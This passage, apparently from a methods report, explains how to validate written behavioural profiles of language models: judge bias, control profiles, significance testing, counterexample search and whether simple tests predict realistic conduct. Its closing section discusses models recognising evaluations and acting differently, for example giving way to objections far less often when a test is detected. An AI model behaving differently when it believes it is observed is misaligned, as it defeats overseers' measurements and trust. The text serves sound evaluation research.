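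The evaluator should also count refusals and unreadable replies as outcomes. In the experiments of Babu and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B declined to state preferences after reading its own self-description, and a score based only on readable answers would miss this change. Slama's team counted refusals when they asked five models which of two possible recipients a user should donate to, and they repeated each refused question up to 100 times. All five models refused more often when a question involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83.

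Where the target chooses between options, half of the samples should reverse the order.

### Keeping the forecasts and the scores apart

The predictor sees the profile and the prompts, and records its forecasts before seeing any outputs. The judge sees the outputs but not the profile or the forecasts, because a judge who has just read that the target gives in easily is more likely to interpret "You may be right" as giving in.

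Using a judge from another family reduces the risk of favouritism. In Contreras's study, three judge models rated the behaviour of 25 others, and no judge rated a model from its own developer. This does not remove errors that all judge models share. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings, so the judges seem to have treated length as verbosity far more than people did.

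Only human labels can reveal an error of this kind. Taubenfeld and colleagues checked 100 of their judge's decisions by hand and agreed with all of them. This is a good result, but the judge's error rate could still be up to about 3%. The judge's task was also easy, since it only had to match each answer to one of two opposing actions.

A model judge can agree fairly well with human labellers on average and still do badly on the harder criteria. In *Measure what Matters* (2025), a model judged the quality of test scenarios, and a psychologist and a police patrol officer labelled some of the same scenarios. Average agreement was respectable, with a kappa of about 0.63, but on individual criteria it ranged from perfect to no better than chance. An evaluator should therefore check the judge separately on each axiom.

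Rare behaviours need the most care. Suppose a target gives way in 10% of conversations, and the judge catches 95% of these cases but also flags 10% of the others by mistake. The measured rate is then

$$0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.10 \times 0.90 = 0.185$$

which is almost twice the true rate, from a judge that is right about 90% of the time. A random set of 100 human labels would contain only about ten real cases, so people should label extra outputs that the judge flagged. The evaluator can then estimate both kinds of error, as long as the calculation allows for the oversampling.

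### What to compare the profile with

Whether 74% correct forecasts is a good result for a profile depends on how well the predictor would have done without it. Five controls help to measure the profile's contribution. Each replaces the profile with other text and keeps the predictor, prompts and scoring the same.

| Control | What the predictor gets instead | What the comparison rules out |
|---|---|---|
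| No profile | The prompt alone | The predictor could have guessed the answers from the prompts |
| Generic profile | A description of AI assistants, of the same length and format | The profile only describes assistants in general, or any text of that length would have helped |
| Another model's profile | A profile of a different model by the same extractor | The profile mostly reflects what this extractor writes about every model |
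| Second extractor's profile | A profile of the same target, from the same transcripts, by another model | The result depends on which model wrote the profile |
| Raw examples | The transcripts that the extractor read | The predictor would have done as well without the axioms |

The no-profile control is the easiest to beat, as Na and colleagues found when they simulated people in economic games. Profiles that only described other people's demographics improved the simulations of bargaining, and irrelevant profiles of matched length improved the simulations of another game. The best profile based on actual behaviour still beat both, but a comparison with no profile would have included gains that any description might have produced.

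A generic profile is likely to be a demanding control for language models, because they often give the same answers. Taubenfeld's team compared single answers from ten models of different families. Even on dilemmas that divided people, at least 83% of the models on average recommended the same action. Predicting the most common recommendation for each dilemma would therefore be right for most of those models, without using information specific to any of them.

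For the third control, the other model should be about as capable as the target, but not the same model with a different reasoning setting, because a near-copy's profile should also fit the target. *Strangers to Themselves* excluded such variants when it used other models to predict a target. The second extractor tests whether a finding holds when a different model writes the profile, but separating an extractor's favouritism from its general strictness requires the crossed design.

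Raw examples are the only control that can outperform an accurate profile without casting doubt on its accuracy. If they do, the extractor has left out something useful. If the two perform equally well, the axioms add no predictive power, but a person can read twenty axioms more easily than 300 transcripts. The examples may also reveal the target through its style, as they seemed to do in the matching test by Yang and colleagues, so a version with paraphrased examples is worth running too.

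### A gain of four points

Suppose a predictor forecasts the target's responses to 500 held-out prompts, once using the target's profile and once using a generic profile. It gets 370 right (74%) with the target's profile and 350 right (70%) with the generic one. The table breaks down these hypothetical results.

| | Generic profile right | Generic profile wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Profile right** | 310 | 60 |
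| **Profile wrong** | 40 | 90 |

The 400 prompts on which both were right or both were wrong do not help to choose between the profiles. The evidence lies in the other 100, which split 60 to 40. If the two were equally good, the split would be about 50 to 50, and McNemar's test measures how far the result is from that:

$$z = \frac{60 - 40}{\sqrt{60 + 40}} = 2.0$$

A value this far from zero would arise by chance about 4.6% of the time, or 5.7% by an exact calculation. These fall on either side of the usual 5% limit. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about 0.1 to 7.9 points, so the profile may be much better than the generic one or hardly better.

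The test also assumes that the 500 prompts are unrelated. Suppose the evaluator wrote 100 questions and had a model reword each of them four times. If the profile's advantage is correlated at 0.25 among versions of the same question, the effective sample size is 250. The value of *z* falls to 1.4, and chance would produce a value at least that far from zero about 16% of the time. If all five versions always gave the same result, the effective sample size would be only 100, and *z* would be 0.9. Resampling whole groups of related prompts gives a confidence interval that accounts for the correlation without anyone having to guess its size.

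Testing many axioms weakens the result in another way. Suppose the 60–40 split belongs to one axiom out of twenty, each tested separately against a generic statement. Even if none of the twenty were any better or worse than its generic counterpart, the chance that at least one test would come out significant at the 5% level is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each axiom then has to reach a *z* of about 3.0, which takes a split of at least 66 to 34 on 100 prompts. Researchers do not always make such a correction. Babu and colleagues, for example, state that their intervals are not adjusted for multiple comparisons.

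An evaluator with a 60–40 result can treat it as tentative and repeat the test on a larger set of new prompts. If the true gain is four points, a test on another 500 prompts would reach significance only about half the time. Using about 1,000 prompts would raise that chance to 80%.

### Searching for counterexamples

Testing on held-out prompts shows how well an axiom holds in ordinary cases within its scope. These prompts may easily miss rare cases where the axiom fails, so the evaluator should also search for failures deliberately.

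*Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* uses a profiler model that reads a set of questions with the target's answers, its written reasoning and a mark for each answer. The profiler proposes a weakness and writes new questions to test it. The procedure keeps the questions that the target gets wrong, filters them for variety and groups them under short descriptions of what goes wrong. The procedure found, for example, that o3-mini tended to accept a fabrication if the prompt repeated it, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet overstated the connection between quantum computing and artificial general intelligence. The method does not depend on these models, which are now old.

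The paper argues that earlier written profiles summarised a single snapshot of outputs and were never tested with new questions. Its own search used fairly few tokens, with roughly a million tokens of input for about 50 successful questions.

The original method searches for wrong answers. To check an axiom, an evaluator would have to search instead for outputs that contradict it, which may well be correct answers. For "gives up a correct answer when the user objects", the profiler would look for objections that the target resists. It might try a user who sounds unsure, or one who objects to a sum that the target has already shown step by step.

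The results depend heavily on the profiler. Questions written by DeepSeek-R1 to make GPT-4o give contradictory probabilities achieved an inconsistency score of 0.62, compared with 0.33 for questions by Llama 3.1 70B. If a weak profiler finds no counterexamples, that is therefore very little evidence that the profile is accurate. Invented scenarios can also lack the pressure that produces a behaviour, as happened when GPT-5.5 wrote them for *Strangers to Themselves*.

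A successful search does not show how common the failures are, because it discards the questions that did not work. If a profiler finds 50 conversations in which the target stands firm, it may have tried 60 or 6,000. Those 50 can suggest an exception to the profile, but the evaluator needs a fresh random sample of prompts to measure how often it occurs.

### Kept, narrowed or dropped

An axiom that reaches every pass mark stays in the profile, along with its measured rate, the interval around that rate and the number of prompts used to measure it.

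An evaluator can narrow an axiom that holds in only part of its scope. If the target gives way on 41% of factual questions but only 5% of arithmetic ones, for example, the evaluator could restrict the axiom to non-arithmetic factual questions. But almost any axiom will do better on some subset of the prompts, and an evaluator who searches enough subsets will find one. Unless the original plan distinguished arithmetic from other questions, the narrowed axiom is a new hypothesis and has to pass on new prompts.

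An axiom should be removed if its rate is wrong throughout its scope, or if judges cannot agree on what would count as an instance. An axiom that is correct but predicts no better than a generic statement does not belong in a list of what distinguishes the target, but it could move to a separate list of traits the target shares with other assistants.

The report should also list the dropped axioms. Otherwise readers can't tell whether three axioms passed out of three or out of sixty.

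### Do simple tests predict realistic conduct?

A profile can pass these checks and still may not describe the target well in the situations people care about, if the held-out prompts are simpler than those situations. Evaluators like short questions with fixed options because they are easy to score. Several studies from 2026 test how far results from such questions carry over to other settings, but they use self-ratings, preferences and rankings, not extracted axioms.

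Taubenfeld and colleagues turned statements from psychological questionnaires into claims about the advice a model gives, such as that it recommends seeing things from another person's side. They asked each model how much it agreed with these claims. Then they gave the models dilemmas that a language model had written from the same claims and three people had checked. In one, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland but has not looked at their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 advised booking at once, while all the people asked preferred to wait.

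All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the dilemmas used for this comparison. This contrast is limited evidence of a mismatch because the midpoint of a rating scale need not correspond to 50% of a particular set of dilemmas. A different set could have produced a rate of 30% from the same models. The self-ratings also often failed to predict which models were more impulsive than others, which is stronger evidence because it does not depend on where the midpoint lies. The researchers told the models to commit to one action, so the study does not cover the hedged advice a user might normally get.

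Slama and colleagues found a much closer link in one setting and almost none in another. They had each model choose between pairs of 72 possible donation recipients and ranked the recipients by its choices. In separate conversations, the models advised a user on which of two recipients to support, and the rankings from the two tasks correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. This is impressive but not very surprising, since "which do you prefer?" and "which should I choose?" are similar questions in a similar format. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were still between 0.80 and 0.91.

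The researchers next told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. The differences were below one percentage point. On harder tasks, which required a model to use tools over several steps, preferences made no detectable difference. However, that test compared only the five most and five least preferred recipients on 69 tasks, and the researchers say it could not have detected a small effect.

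Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran a similar test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, and also checked whether the models' preferences affected the quality of their work. Rankings based on simple choices predicted seven models' further choices of the same kind with 94.4% accuracy. The researchers then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that the best entry would fund an outcome the model had ranked high or low. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is no better than chance.

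A null result of this kind could mean that the judges cannot detect a difference in effort. To check, Zhou and Ackerman added a plain instruction to try hard, and the judges then preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time. An evaluator of profiles can run an equivalent check by instructing a model to give way in 40% of conversations, measuring how often it does, and seeing whether the procedure recovers the measured rate. If it does not, a poor score for a real profile is little evidence that the profile is wrong.

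The third comparison uses rankings of values, which are closer to axioms because they come from what models did. Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, took the scored answers that Zhang and colleagues had collected in their stress tests, where each request sets two values against each other. They gave every value a strength θ for each model, so that value *A* prevails over value *B* with probability

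$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

apart from an extra term for requests worded to favour one side. Grok 4 had a strength of 3.69 for "dramatic craft" and −3.41 for "narrative restraint", which implies that drama should win more than 99.9% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini had a smaller gap of 1.73, which implies about 85%.

On requests left out of the fitting, the rankings correctly predicted the winning value 88.1% of the time for Grok 4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62.4% for o4-mini, where guessing would give 50%. A short list of priorities seems to describe some models much better than others. However, the researchers split the requests at random, and Zhang and colleagues had written several versions of many of them. Related requests may have ended up in both the fitting and test sets, which would make the accuracy look better than it is.

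Hua's team then tried the rankings on longer conversations, in which an auditing tool called Petri questioned four of the more predictable models about 20 pairs of values. The rankings predicted the preferred value better than chance. They were less reliable at predicting which of two models would favour a value more strongly, and did so for only some pairs of models. The team had chosen pairs of values with large predicted differences, so the result probably overstates how well the rankings would do on a random selection.

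Hua and colleagues also tested whether models would accept borderline requests more readily if the wording appealed to a value the models ranked high. The appeals made almost no difference, but this is weak evidence against the rankings because some of them were hardly relevant. For example, Grok 4 valued academic excellence, so in one request the user asked why women are terrible drivers and mentioned having just done well in a calculus exam. Hua and colleagues describe the work as an interim note and stress that the samples were small.

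Preferences inferred from a model's answers to direct questions can also fail to predict its choices in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted each model's preferences to such answers, then predicted its choices in the final round of several games, when it had no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would earn for itself. Errors in predicting the partner's earnings and the effect on the environment varied by game and model.

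Preferences carried over best to advice about the same choice and worst to the quality of the work. An axiom's stated scope should therefore include the kind of task as well as the topic. An axiom that passes on multiple-choice questions about objections should be limited to multiple-choice questions until the evaluator has checked it against a sample of longer conversations.

### When the target recognises a test

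Language models can sometimes tell that a prompt comes from an evaluation. Slama and colleagues mention this as a limitation of their study, citing earlier work in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet often recognised alignment tests. They say it is unclear how this would have affected their results.

For a profile, recognition matters if it changes the behaviour that an axiom describes. Suppose a target recognises 60% of test prompts. It gives way to 10% of objections when it recognises a test and to 50% when it does not. The measured rate is

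$$0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.50 = 0.26$$

while real users, whose messages do not look like tests, would see a rate of 50%. An axiom that states 26% would pass on held-out prompts, because those prompts come from the same kind of test as the transcripts that the extractor read. A larger sample would only make the wrong figure more precise.

One way to check whether the test format affects the target's behaviour is to send the same objection in two versions. One looks like a test, with a numbered question, lettered options and an instruction to answer with a single letter. The other raises the objection in an ordinary conversation about homework. If the target changes its answer at different rates in the two versions, the axiom has to mention the format, whatever the reason for the difference. The target may have recognised the test, or it may switch a letter more readily than it retracts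 a paragraph.

Searching the target's written reasoning for remarks about being tested can help separate these explanations. However, a target may recognise a test without mentioning it, and many evaluations turn reasoning off.

Where users have agreed to their use, real conversations are the best source of held-out prompts. But users who object to an answer are sometimes right, so to find out whether the target gives up correct answers outside a test, people would first have to pick out the conversations in which its original answer was correct.
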